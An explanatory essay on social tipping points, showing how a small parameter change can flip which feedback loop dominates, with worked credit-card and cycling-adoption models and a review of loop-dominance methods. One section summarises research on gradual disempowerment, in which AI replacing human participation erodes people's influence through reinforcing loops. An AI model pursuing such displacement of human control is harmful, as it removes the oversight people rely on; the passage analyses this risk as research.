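# Social tipping points where a small parameter change flips which feedback loop dominates

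## Feedback loops, parameters and tipping points

A social tipping point is a threshold past which a change in a society starts to reinforce itself and carries the society to a different state that is hard to leave. The term comes from sociology. Climate scientists later applied it to ice sheets and ocean currents, and the two fields have exchanged ideas since. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives as social examples the switch from smoking to not smoking as the norm and the end of apartheid in South Africa. Tipping points interest policymakers partly because, when two opposing processes in a society are nearly equal in strength, a small change in a single number, such as a tax rate, may decide which one prevails, and the effect may then be far larger than the change.

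Credit card debt shows how that can happen. Suppose a cardholder owes $1,000 and makes no new purchases. The issuer adds 2 per cent interest a month, and the cardholder repays 2.5 per cent of the balance. The balance is a stock, a quantity that accumulates or drains over time. The two percentages are parameters, numbers that stay fixed while the system runs but can be changed from outside. Interest forms a reinforcing loop, a closed chain of causes that amplifies a change in a stock, because a bigger balance brings more interest, which makes the balance bigger still. Repayment forms a balancing loop, a closed chain of causes that counteracts a change, because a bigger balance also brings a bigger repayment. Repayment is slightly stronger here, so the debt shrinks by about half a per cent a month, to roughly $548 after ten years. If the repayment rate were one percentage point lower, at 1.5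 per cent, the debt would instead grow to roughly $1,819.

The dominant loop is the loop (or group of loops) that accounts for most of a stock's behaviour at a given time. On the card, dominance shifts exactly where the two percentages are equal. A cut in the repayment rate from 12 per cent to 11 is as large as the cut from 2.5 to 1.5, but it only makes the debt disappear a little more slowly. The effect of a parameter change therefore depends less on its size than on how close the parameter already was to the point of equality, and nobody can tell how close it was from the parameter alone.

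### Meadows's ranking and its exception

Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, thought that most parameters are far from any tipping point. In her essay *Leverage Points* (1999), she ranked twelve places to intervene in a system by effectiveness and put parameters, such as subsidies and taxes, last.

| Rank | Place to intervene |
|---|---|
| 12 (weakest) | Parameters, such as subsidies, taxes and standards |
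| 11 | The size of buffer stocks relative to what flows through them |
| 10 | The physical layout of stocks and flows, such as a transport network |
| 9 | The length of delays |
| 8 | The strength of balancing loops |
| 7 | The gain of reinforcing loops |
| 6 | Who receives what information |
| 5 | The rules: incentives, punishments, constraints |
| 4 | The power to change the system's own structure |
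| 3 | The goals of the system |
| 2 | The outlook from which goals and rules arise |
| 1 (strongest) | The ability to step outside any such outlook |

Her reason was that changing a parameter doesn't change the system's structure. The same loops run under the same rules, somewhat faster or slower, which she thought rarely revives a stagnant system or restrains one that is growing out of control. People still fight over parameters because they matter in the short term to those directly affected. She estimated that as much as 99 per cent of the attention goes to parameters.

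But Meadows wrote that parameters gain leverage when they "go into ranges that kick off one of the items" higher on her list. Her examples were interest rates and birth rates, because each sets the gain of a reinforcing loop, which is place 7. The cardholder's repayment rate works in the same way through place 8. She also warned that such critical numbers are rarer than people suppose, since most systems have evolved or been designed to stay clear of them. She offered the order of her list as a tentative judgement from years of modelling, not a measurement, so it cannot settle whether a particular tax is an exception, though it does put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks so.

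### What counts as a tipping point

The credit card is a poor example of a tipping point. Changing the repayment rate can make the debt grow instead of shrink, but the debt starts to shrink again if the rate returns to 2.5 per cent. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for systems that combine self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. If any of these is weak or absent, they call the change an important transition.

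The feedback has to be strong as well as reinforcing. Its strength is the loop gain, *g*: how much further change one unit of change produces after going once round the loop. Abrams and colleagues write it as

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

where Δx(t) is the change on round *t*. If *g* is below 1, each round adds less than the round before, and the total settles at 1/(1 − g) times the original change. A gain of 0.5 doubles the original change. A gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10, and a gain of 0.99 by 100. From 1 upward the sum has no finite value, and the change keeps going until something outside the loop limits it.

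Arctic sea ice loss and warming reinforce each other, but too weakly to sustain the change on their own. In *Key concepts*, part of the 2023 Global Tipping Points Report, Lenton, Abrams and colleagues cite observations suggesting that one degree of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and that the darker sea then adds another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. If that ratio held on every round, the initial degree of warming would level off at a total of 1.4 to 2 degrees. They say that only a small subset of reinforcing loops can get strong enough to sustain a change without outside help.

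In threshold behaviour, conditions change for a long while with little effect, and then a slight further change brings on a different state. This shift is usually called "abrupt", which misleads people because the word does not mean fast here. The collapse of an ice sheet over thousands of years counts as abrupt because the sheet took far longer to form. Fast change can also happen without a threshold. Smartphones spread quickly, with network effects and a good deal of lock-in, but Abrams and colleagues do not call this a tipping point because adoption showed no sharp threshold.

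They are more lenient about electric cars. In their comparison of cases, the only sign of a threshold they list for electric-car adoption is an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then slow again. This is weak evidence because almost any successful product, smartphones included, follows an S-curve as it spreads and then runs out of new buyers. The shape therefore cannot distinguish tipping from ordinary diffusion.

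Persistence means that the system does not return to its earlier state by itself once the cause is gone. A lake turned murky by nutrient run-off usually stays murky until the run-off falls far below the level that made it murky. This asymmetry is called hysteresis. People may still reverse such a change deliberately, but in social systems the effort required varies widely. The users of a messaging platform can agree to move to another one, with some difficulty. A city locked into old infrastructure typically needs decades, because its buildings and roads have to wear out first.

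Not all researchers require the full set of criteria. Lenton and colleagues, several of whom also co-authored the 2026 synthesis, had chosen a definition that includes gradual and reversible tipping points. Krueger and colleagues note that a "critical" transition in physics need not involve a jump. As a metal cools past its critical temperature, for example, its magnetization grows continuously from zero. The strict definition is more useful for policy because persistence determines how long a government has to keep paying. The government can end a subsidy if the new state sustains itself, but otherwise has to fund it permanently.

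Even a real threshold can move. Abrams and colleagues name six conditions that affect the adoption of electric cars, including the price gap with petrol cars, the density of chargers, policy incentives and the price of petrol. The threshold is a boundary across the possible combinations of all six. Expensive petrol and generous incentives may tip adoption where chargers are scarce, and a dense charging network may tip it without much policy support. A claim such as "adoption tips at a subsidy of X" therefore holds only while the other five conditions stay the same. Abrams and colleagues rate social thresholds the weakest among the kinds of system they compare, because people can see a threshold coming and act in ways that shift it.

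### Pushing the state and changing the parameter

Suppose a government wants electric cars to spread on their own. It could give cars to enough households that the rest follow, which changes the stock of adopters but no parameters. Or it could make the cars cheaper for everyone, which changes a parameter and lets the stock respond. Lenton and colleagues explain thresholds with a tilted chair, which returns upright after a small lean but falls if it tips past its balance point. The chair can also illustrate the two policies. A shove, like the giveaway, can push the chair past its balance point. Shortening its back legs, like the price cut, moves the balance point, so a lean that used to be safe can tip it over.

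*Tipping Points* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) formalizes this distinction. It defines a tip as a discontinuity between the present and future states of a system. In a direct tip, a gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in that same variable, as when one more adopter causes everyone else to adopt. In a contextual tip, a gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in another, as when human rights in a country deteriorate until an uprising becomes possible. Lamberson and Page argue that scholars and writers tend to focus on direct tips, although a contextual tip often makes the direct one possible. For example, the last campaigner to win a convert may get the credit for a change that years of falling prices made possible. However, the variable that sets the context corresponds only loosely to a parameter, since it may be a slow-moving stock that no government controls.

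*Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition* (Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes kicks, which move a system's current state, from shifts, which change its underlying rules. Its example of a shift is Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which bound later governments to an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050, with five-yearly carbon budgets and an expert committee reporting to parliament.

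Their example of a kick, a subsidy for renewable energy, is more awkward because a subsidy rate is a parameter. The label makes sense given what remains when the subsidy ends. Solar panels have become cheaper as manufacturers have built more of them, so money spent on panels also adds to a lasting stock of experience. The subsidy changes a parameter for buyers while it runs, but its lasting effect is that of a kick. Farmer and colleagues concede that interventions in practice usually mix kicks and parameter changes. A follow-up paper, *Sensitive intervention points* (Mealy, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues, 2023), assesses candidate interventions by potential impact, risk and ease of implementation. One that it identifies as promising is for central banks to mark down the value of polluting assets that borrowers pledge as collateral, which is close to changing the sort of number Meadows put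 at the bottom of her list.

Transfers are similarly ambiguous. A single cash grant adds to a household's stock of wealth but leaves its other circumstances unchanged, while a guaranteed monthly payment changes a parameter for as long as it continues. In the credit card example, a $300 grant to the cardholder who repays only 1.5 per cent a month reduces the debt to $700, but it climbs back to $1,000 in about six years. A one-off push has a lasting effect only if it carries the system past a balance point, and this system has none between debt and solvency.

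Chance events can also push a system past a tipping point, and the speed of a change can matter as much as its size. Lenton and colleagues use the example of a power grid, where controllers form a balancing loop by switching on power stations as demand rises. The controllers may keep up with a slow rise, but the grid may black out if demand reaches the same level faster than they expected.

### Gradual disempowerment

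Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed the idea as a contrast to scenarios in which AI seizes power suddenly. They argue that these societal systems serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. This could happen without any AI scheming, because firms and governments would be following ordinary incentives, and those that replace people would outcompete those that insist on keeping them in charge. Several of the mechanisms are reinforcing loops. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in human skill at it, which makes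 the takeover more likely. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence law and public opinion, and so profit more. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one domain to spread to the others and think the result could be effectively irreversible.

That account includes reinforcement and persistence, but nobody has located a threshold, and Kulveit and colleagues list where tipping points lie among the open research questions. People who are losing influence can strike, boycott, vote or demand regulation, which creates balancing loops. But each of these responses depends on the influence they are losing, so the balancing loops may weaken just as people come to need them.

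Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, to redistribute income and to subsidise human participation in key sectors. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind the others. They also worry that citizens who live on state support lose some of their influence over the state. Most of this pessimism fits Meadows's ordinary case, in which changing a parameter slows the dominant loop but leaves it dominant. To be her exception and switch which loop dominates, a tax, subsidy or transfer would have to be set close to the point where a balancing loop takes over.

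A model in which some tax rate flips the outcome would be weak evidence for that, because such models are easy to build, and the credit card example is one. Data from real economies would also have to show the threshold. A government would then have to be able to find the threshold and keep the tax rate on the right side of it as wages, technology and foreign competition shift it. Krueger and colleagues propose a similar test for any claimed tipping point, asking whether it is real, measurable and steerable, and for whom.

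## How a small change in a parameter switches the dominant loop

The two loops on the credit card are easy to compare because interest and repayment are both fixed percentages of the balance. In most social systems a loop gets stronger or weaker as the stock grows, so modellers need a rule for telling which loop dominates at a given moment. George Richardson, in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity* (1995), proposed one for systems with a single stock, x. It starts from the stock's rate of change, dx/dt, and looks at how that rate responds when the stock is slightly larger:

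dominant polarity = sign of d(dx/dt)/dx

Reinforcing loops dominate when the derivative of dx/dt with respect to the stock x is positive, because a slightly larger stock then grows faster or shrinks more slowly. Balancing loops dominate when the derivative is negative. For the cardholder whose debt x grows by 2 per cent a month in interest and who repays 2.5 per cent of it, dx/dt = (0.02 − 0.025)x. The derivative is −0.005, so the balancing loop dominates. Cutting the repayment rate to 1.5 per cent changes the derivative to +0.005, and the reinforcing loop becomes dominant.

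The rule compares only reinforcing loops with balancing ones, so the sign stays the same when one balancing loop overtakes another. Models with several stocks need other methods.

### Reinforcing loops with a gain below one

Richardson's definition explains why some reinforcing loops settle down instead of running away. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby noticed this behavior and took it as a sign that feedback was an inadequate tool for understanding complex systems. Richardson replies that such systems also contain a balancing loop, which is always dominant.

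His example is the consumption multiplier from economics. People spend a fraction c of their average income x, and their spending becomes other people's income. If the government spends G, and average income adjusts to actual income over a time T, then

dx/dt = (G + cx − x)/T

The reinforcing loop is the term cx, and the balancing loop is the term −x, which arises because past income drops out of the average and people have to earn it again. The derivative is (c − 1)/T, which is negative whenever people spend less than their whole income. With c = 0.8, each dollar of average income generates 80 cents of new income, but keeping the average steady takes a full dollar. The loop still amplifies spending by the factor 1/(1 − g) from the previous section, so $100 of government spending ends up as $500 of income.

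### Shifts over time and shifts from a parameter

Suppose that cycling to work spreads through a town by word of mouth. Let x be the share of commuters who cycle, a the rate at which each cyclist wins over others while hardly anyone cycles, and d the rate at which cyclists give up:

dx/dt = a x(1 − x) − d x

The factor 1 − x is included because only people who don't already cycle can be persuaded to start. With a = 1 and d = 0.2 a year, cycling follows an S-curve and levels off at 80 per cent of commuters. The dominant polarity is the sign of 0.8 − 2x, so the reinforcing loop dominates until 40 per cent of commuters cycle, and the balancing loops dominate after that. Hayward (2012), in *Model Behavior and the Strengths of Causal Loops*, divides the later stage of this kind of growth into two phases. At first, the two balancing loops outweigh word of mouth only in combination. Later (here,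 beyond 50 per cent), the shortage of people left to persuade outweighs it alone.

Throughout this process, a and d stay fixed. The parameters already determine the final level, and the shift halfway up the curve happens on the way to it, so a government learns nothing about the effect of a tax by observing that shift.

Raising d above a, by contrast, turns the polarity near x = 0 from positive to negative, and cycling dies out whatever its starting level. Only this kind of switch matters for setting a tax or subsidy, because it depends on a number that policy can change. It isn't a tipping point in the strict sense, since cycling will grow back if d falls below a again while a few cyclists remain.

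### A fold, worked through

A small change in how people persuade each other produces a real tipping point. Suppose that a lone cyclist convinces nobody, and that commuters take up cycling only when two cyclists work on them together. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, built a model of adoption that combines one-to-one with group persuasion. With the one-to-one part set to zero, their equation becomes

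dx/dt = p x²(1 − x) − d x

where p is the strength of group persuasion and x² replaces x because it takes two cyclists to make a convert.

If p = 4, each cyclist brings in an average of 4x(1 − x) recruits a year. This number is low when few people cycle, because pairs of cyclists are rare, and when nearly everyone does, because hardly anyone is left to recruit. It peaks at 1, when half of commuters cycle, so recruitment can match a rate of giving up of at most d = 1.

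At d = 0.99, recruitment and giving up are equal at two levels, x = (1 ± √(1 − d))/2, or 0.45 and 0.55. Recruitment exceeds giving up only between these levels. The state at 0.55 is stable because x returns to it after a small disturbance. The state at 0.45 is unstable because any disturbance moves x further away, so it acts as a critical mass. A town that starts above it ends up with 55 per cent cycling, and one that starts below it ends up with none. Richardson's derivative, here 4(2x − 3x²) − d, is −0.22 at the upper state and +0.18 at the lower one.

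At d = 1.01, recruitment falls short at every level, so x falls to zero from any starting point. As d rises towards 1, the stable and unstable states approach each other until they meet at x = 0.5 and vanish, which is called a fold or saddle-node threshold.

The dominant loop type changes twice as x falls. Balancing loops dominate until x is just below 0.50. The reinforcing loop then speeds up the decline, because fewer cyclists form fewer pairs, which bring in fewer recruits. Below about 0.17 the balancing loops dominate again, and x settles at zero. Richardson found the same sequence in a model of a hunted animal population. He conjectured that every sudden switch of this kind occurs at an equilibrium where the dominant polarity can turn from negative to positive, but warned that he was generalizing from one example.

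### Why undoing the change is not enough

If the town now lowers d back to 0.99, cycling does not return. At x = 0 the derivative is −d, which is negative for every positive d, so zero stays stable however far the town lowers the rate. This is an extreme form of hysteresis. To restore cycling, the town also has to push x above the unstable state, for example by lending bicycles to enough people at once. The share of commuters it has to reach falls from 45 per cent at d = 0.99 to about 15 per cent at d = 0.5 and about 5 per cent at d = 0.2, but stays above zero for every positive d.

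Few behaviours spread through groups alone. The review *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2024) notes that a behaviour can hardly take off from low levels that way and needs some one-to-one contagion to start the group effects. Once the model includes both, a parameter change can restore cycling without a push, but it has to be larger than the change that destroyed it. In the full model of Iacopini and colleagues, with p = 2.5 and d = 1, cycling collapses when the rate of one-to-one persuasion, a, falls below 0.66, and does not restart by itself until a exceeds 1. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting level. At a = 0.75, for example, cycling has to start above 20 per cent to settle at 50 per cent.

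Their simulations with 2,000 individuals agreed with the equations. Within the range where both outcomes are possible, a behaviour that started with 1 per cent of the population died out, and one that started with 40 per cent lasted. They found the same jump when they simulated adoption on contact patterns recorded in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. Because the adoption was simulated, these results show that the jump occurs with realistic patterns of contact, but they are not evidence that people adopt behaviours in this way.

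### Thresholds without a jump

If group persuasion is weak (p no greater than d), the fold disappears from the full model and only the threshold at a = d remains. This threshold is transcritical, meaning that two states exchange stability there. With no group persuasion, those states are zero and 1 − d/a, so if a = 1, raising d from 0.99 to 1.01 reduces the share of cyclists from 1 per cent to zero. This switches the dominant loop near zero, but hardly anyone in the town would notice. Some models of wealth taxation also have a transcritical threshold.

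The kind of threshold a town has depends on how recruitment per cyclist changes as cycling spreads. A diagram of the loops would not show this, because both versions have a reinforcing loop of persuasion, and balancing loops from people giving up and from the shrinking pool of people to persuade. With one-to-one persuasion, recruitment per cyclist only falls, but with strong group persuasion it rises to a peak before falling, which is the condition Richardson gives for the sudden collapse of the hunted population. A policymaker who suspects a fold can therefore check whether each adopter becomes more persuasive as the number of adopters grows, at least for a while.

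### Tipping by chance

In the examples so far, a system tips only because a parameter has crossed a threshold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from noise-induced and rate-induced tipping, both of which can occur before the parameter reaches the threshold.

In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations carry the system past the unstable state while the parameters stay constant. At d = 0.99, a series of random declines that takes cycling from 55 per cent to below 45 per cent will probably lead to its collapse. The town's expected wait before this happens depends on the barrier between the stable and unstable states, which is like the hill a ball has to climb to leave a valley. According to Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, the logarithm of the average wait is proportional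 to the height of the barrier divided by the variance of the noise, as long as the noise is weak.

The barrier shrinks quickly near a fold. In the cycling model with p = 4, it is only an eighth as high at d = 0.99 as at d = 0.96. In a town of 3,000 commuters where chance affects only the timing of individual decisions, the average wait for a collapse is more than 100 million years at d = 0.96, but only a few hundred at d = 0.99. With 30,000 commuters, it would be billions of years even at d = 0.99. Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* that switching times grow exponentially with population size in a basic model of interacting units, and that this growth is weaker near the critical point.

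These figures probably make large towns look safer than they are. A hard winter or a widely reported accident can discourage many cyclists at once, and such shared shocks do not average out in a large population.

Chance also makes thresholds harder to find. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) shows that seemingly identical populations can end up in very different states near a fold, and that this uncertainty shrinks only slowly as populations grow. Two neighbouring towns may therefore have the same threshold even if only one of them tips at a given subsidy.

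### Tipping through speed

Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change faster than the system can adapt. The stable state still exists but has moved, and the system has fallen so far behind that the unstable state now lies between them. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, give a test for whether this can happen. If the unstable state under the new conditions lies beyond the stable state under the old ones, a fast enough change will tip the system, though a slow one of the same size may not.

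England reportedly came close to a blackout in 1990 in much the same way as the power grid in the previous section. The grid operator had prepared for high demand after a football semi-final, but not for extra time and penalties.

Some systems with a fold are not vulnerable in this way. In the cycling model with group persuasion alone, the stable state never falls below 0.5 and the unstable state never rises above it. So if a town is at the stable state, no change in d, however abrupt, can raise the unstable state above the town's current state. That can happen only if a parameter moves both states in the same direction.

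Japan's inland fishing cooperatives may be a social example, but the evidence is thin. Their membership rose from 215,384 in 1963 to 567,113 in 1983, then fell to 213,182 by 2023. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, fitted a model in which membership shrinks whenever it is below a critical level, which rises as membership becomes less attractive. In the best fit, the critical level overtakes membership in late 1983 and the last member leaves in 2051. The curve follows the data well, but it has seven adjustable parameters for twelve data points, and nobody has measured the critical level separately. An ageing membership, which Yoshioka also mentions, could produce a similar rise and fall without any threshold.

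### How long the change has to last

A system that has crossed a fold declines slowly at first. At d = 1.01, recruitment is only slightly below losses while x is near 0.5, so cycling takes about 16 years to fall from 55 to 45 per cent, then only about 11 more to reach 5 per cent. If the town returns d to 0.99 within those first 16 years, cycling recovers by itself.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a rule for parameters that rise smoothly past a fold and come back. The system avoids tipping if the peak excess, multiplied by the square of the time spent beyond the threshold, stays below a constant that depends on the system. For the cycling model this constant is 4, so a peak of d = 1.01 is safe for up to 20 years and a peak of 1.04 for up to 10. The rule holds for slow, shallow excursions. *Constraining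 safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that for larger excursions, the permitted time shrinks faster than this rule implies.

The delay gives governments time to correct a mistake, but it can also cause a temporary policy to fail. A subsidy that pushes a parameter past a fold may expire before the system has moved far enough to keep changing without it, and an early evaluation would show almost no effect.

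The same increase of 0.02 in the rate at which cyclists give up can therefore wipe out cycling or make almost no difference:

| Type of threshold | Change in d | Share of commuters who cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.50 to 0.52, permanently | Falls from 85.4 to 84.6 per cent |
| Fold | 0.99 to 1.01, permanently | Falls from 55 per cent to zero |
| Fold | 0.99 to 1.01 for ten years, then back | Falls from 55 to 49 per cent, then recovers |
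| Transcritical | 0.99 to 1.01, permanently | Falls from 1 per cent to zero |

A small change in a parameter has a large effect only when the parameter starts close to the threshold, the threshold is a fold or a similar bifurcation, and the change lasts long enough.

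## Measuring which loop dominates and how near a threshold is

To exploit a threshold, a government has to know which loop dominates now and how far the parameter is from the threshold. In the credit card example, repayment dominates because it is 2.5 per cent and interest is 2 per cent. Repayment would have to fall by a fifth before interest took over.

Models of societies usually have several stocks, so Richardson's rule is not enough. Researchers in system dynamics, the field that simulates stocks and feedback loops, have developed several ways to compute comparable shares for such models. Ecologists and climate scientists instead look for signs of an approaching threshold in data, without identifying the loops.

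### Switching a loop off

The most direct test is to remove a loop from a simulation and see whether the behaviour changes. Modellers had long done this, and Ford's *A Behavioral Approach to Feedback Loop Dominance Analysis* turned it into a procedure. The modeller picks one variable and a period in which it follows a single pattern, changing at a constant pace (linear), faster and faster (exponential) or more and more slowly (logarithmic). The modeller then cuts one loop and reruns the simulation. If the pattern changes, that loop dominated the variable during that period. The modeller restores the loop and tests the next one.

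Ford's example is a construction project in which a tenth of the work is available at the start and each completed task releases another, as finished floors allow builders to start on higher ones. This release of tasks forms a reinforcing loop. Each completed task also leaves one fewer waiting, which forms a balancing loop. With both loops running, the number of completed tasks grows linearly until day 27 and then levels off. Without the reinforcing loop, growth slows from the beginning, so the reinforcing loop dominates until day 27. Without the balancing loop, growth is exponential for the first seven days, so the balancing loop also dominates during those days. Two loops of opposite types can therefore dominate at once, because the linear growth requires both.

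The procedure works for any simulation and needs no calculus. However, there is often more than one way to cut a loop, and Ford acknowledges that different cuts may produce different behaviour. The procedure can also miss loops when either of two could produce the pattern alone. Cutting only one then leaves the pattern unchanged, so the modeller has to think of cutting both.

### Pathways and eigenvalues

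Other methods leave the model intact and calculate how much each loop contributes. Pathway methods explain curvature, meaning whether a stock's change is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose a stock y affects another stock x through a flow f. In Loop Impact, which Hayward and Boswell (2014), in *Model behaviour and the concept of loop impact*, introduced, the impact of y on x is

impact = (∂f/∂y) × (dy/dt)/(dx/dt)

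The first factor is the sensitivity of the flow to y, and the second is how fast y moves relative to x. A sensitive link therefore has little impact while y hardly moves. In a loop with one stock, the second factor is 1, and the impact is the loop's term in Richardson's derivative, which is 0.02 for interest on the card and −0.025 for repayment. A loop through several stocks has a separate impact on each of them. Hayward (2020), in *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure of Feedback*, tried averaging these impacts into one number per loop, but found that this obscured the connection between the loop and each stock's behavior.

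The older pathway participation metric converts the same impacts to percentages, then identifies the largest single influence that pushes in the direction of the observed curvature. Loop Impact instead identifies the smallest group of loops of one type that outweighs all the loops of the other type. Kampmann and Oliva, in *Analytical methods for structural dominance analysis in system dynamics*, think that identifying only one influence is a significant weakness, since two balancing loops may jointly overpower a reinforcing loop that is stronger than either.

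Eigenvalue elasticity analysis bears more directly on thresholds. It approximates the model at each moment by a linear one, whose behaviour is a sum of terms of the form exp(λt). Each λ is an eigenvalue. If it is negative, small disturbances die away, and if it is positive, they grow. (Complex eigenvalues produce oscillations.) The analyst then asks how much an eigenvalue would change if a loop of strength k became slightly stronger:

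elasticity = (∂λ/∂k) × (k/λ)

With one stock, the only eigenvalue, λ, is Richardson's derivative. In the cycling model with group persuasion (p = 4), λ at the stable state is −2.41 when cyclists give up at a rate of d = 0.5, and making the reinforcing loop 1 per cent stronger moves λ only 0.4 per cent of the way to zero. At d = 0.99, just short of the fold, λ is −0.22, and the same increase in loop strength moves it 9 per cent of the way to zero. The elasticity is the change in λ, as a fraction of λ, divided by the fractional change in loop strength. It grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so analysts often leave out the division by λ.

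*An Evaluation of Structural Loop Analysis on Dynamic Models* (Abram, 2018) applied this analysis to a model of a lake that suddenly turns murky as phosphorus accumulates. One of the model's three eigenvalues became positive during the transition. Abram attributed the growing instability beforehand to one reinforcing loop, and most of the lake's stability to one balancing loop. The method became unwieldy when Abram added a local population, migration, a local government and interacting species. The larger model had seven eigenvalues and 17 loops, and finding the dominant loops required comparing 14 plots.

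The effort can be worthwhile because intuition about loops is unreliable. Kampmann and Oliva recall a well-known model of long economic waves, in which firms order more when deliveries slow down, which delays deliveries further. Eigenvalue analysis showed that this hoarding loop had a negligible effect, although modellers had thought it did much to amplify the waves.

### Loops That Matter, step by step

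The Loops That Matter method gives each loop a percentage at each moment, using only numbers the simulation already produces. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein designed it for modellers without much mathematics (*Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, 2019). The commercial simulator Stella now includes it.

For example, in a simpler version of the cycling town, cyclists persuade others one to one, and nobody gives up. The number of new cyclists per year, as a fraction of the population, is the share who cycle times the share who don't. The reinforcing loop runs through the first factor and the balancing loop through the second. If the share of cyclists rises from 0.20 to 0.21 over about three weeks, recruitment rises from 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.1600 to 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.1659, a change of 0.0059.

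The modeller starts with the link score, which measures how much of a variable's latest change came from one of its inputs:

link score (x → z) = |Δₓz / Δz| × sign(Δₓz / Δx)

Here Δz is the actual change in z, and Δₓz is the change in z if only x had changed. If only the number of cyclists had changed, recruitment would have been 0.21 × 0.80 = 0.1680, an increase of 0.0080, so the score of that link is 0.0080/0.0059 = 1.36. If only the pool of non-cyclists had changed, recruitment would have been 0.20 × 0.79 = 0.1580, a fall of 0.0020, so the score of that link is 0.34. This score is positive because recruitment would have fallen along with the pool.

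A loop's score is the product of the scores of its links. The link from recruitment to the stock of cyclists scores 1 because nothing else changes that stock. The link from cyclists to the remaining pool scores −1 because one grows as the other shrinks. The reinforcing loop therefore scores 1.36 and the balancing loop −0.34.

Dividing each loop score by the sum of their absolute values, 1.70, gives 80 per cent and −20 per cent. The sign only marks the type of loop. Repeating the calculation for later steps of one percentage point shows when dominance shifts:

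| Commuters who cycle at the start of the step | Raw scores (reinforcing, balancing) | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.36, −0.34 | 80, −20 |
| 40 per cent | 3.2, −2.1 | 60, −40 |
| 49 per cent | 51, −49 | 51, −49 |
| 51 per cent | 16, −17 | 49, −51 |
| 60 per cent | 1.9, −2.9 | 40, −60 |
| 80 per cent | 0.3, −1.3 | 20, −80 |

Dominance shifts when half of commuters cycle. The raw scores become very large at that point because recruitment is at its peak, where the loops' strong effects nearly cancel and recruitment hardly changes. Only the percentages are worth comparing. If cyclists also give up cycling at a rate of 0.2 a year, there are three loops, and the reinforcing loop's share drops to 50 per cent when 40 per cent of commuters cycle, which is where Richardson's rule puts the shift.

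The original method was flawed because merging flows could change the score of a link from a flow to a stock. Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein's *Improving Loops that Matter* gives the example of an inflow that rises from 5 to 10 while an outflow rises from 4 to 5. The original formula divided the outflow, 5, by the net flow, also 5, and gave the outflow a score of magnitude 1. But if the modeller merged the two flows into one, the score became 1/4, because the outflow accounted for 1 unit of the 4-unit change in the net flow. The corrected formula gives 1/4 in both cases. With this correction, each loop's percentage in a one-stock model is its share of the summed strengths, as in the credit card example.

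### Where the methods disagree

The methods mostly agree on simple models of growth. Hayward and Roach, in *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods*, applied several of them to a model of an infection from which nobody recovers. The model has the same form as the cycling example. The impact of contagion falls from 0.5 to zero, while that of the shrinking pool of healthy people goes from near zero to −0.5. The two impacts are equal in size, at 0.25, when growth is fastest. Loops That Matter and eigenvalue analysis put the shift in dominance at the same point.

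Methods for identifying the dominant loop start to give different results when a model has a third loop. One example is a model of yeast that poison themselves with the alcohol they make. For the short phase when the population starts to crash, Loops That Matter and the pathway participation metric identify alcohol killing cells as the cause. Ford's method adds the loop in which alcohol slows births, and eigenvalue analysis adds natural deaths instead.

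Dominance is harder to measure in systems that oscillate. Hayward and Roach simulated a factory that hires workers when its inventory runs low and lays them off when it is full. According to the pathway methods, the loop that dominates the workforce switches back and forth in every cycle, although the structure of the factory never changes. Schoenberg and colleagues had presented the original Loops That Matter method as avoiding this problem, because it attributed the whole oscillation to the loop linking inventory and workforce. But Hayward and Roach found that, in their version of the factory, the method's percentages alternate in much the same way as the pathway metric. They conclude that none of the methods is wrong and that each measures something different.

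Sato (2017), in *Dominance Analysis Using Pathway Force Decomposition*, explains some of the disagreement by separating two meanings of "dominant". An influence is necessary if the curvature would change sign without it, and sufficient if it outweighs all opposing influences on its own. Ford's method removes loops one at a time, so it finds necessary ones. Loop Impact finds sufficient loops or groups of loops. Sato calls an influence, or a set of them, dominant only if it is both necessary and sufficient.

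The distinction also gives a measure of fragility. Suppose three loops push one way against an opposing loop of strength 5. If their strengths are 6, 6 and 1, losing any one of them does not change the system's direction. If they are 3, 3 and 1, they still outweigh the opposing loop by 7 to 5, but losing either of the larger ones reverses the direction. Sato reports that shifts in dominance occur in such fragile states, where several influences are necessary and none is sufficient. The evidence is narrow because the tests cover only three versions of one growth model. In the version with an extra loop for deaths, the fragile phase begins right after growth starts to slow and ends when one balancing loop becomes strong enough to prevail alone.

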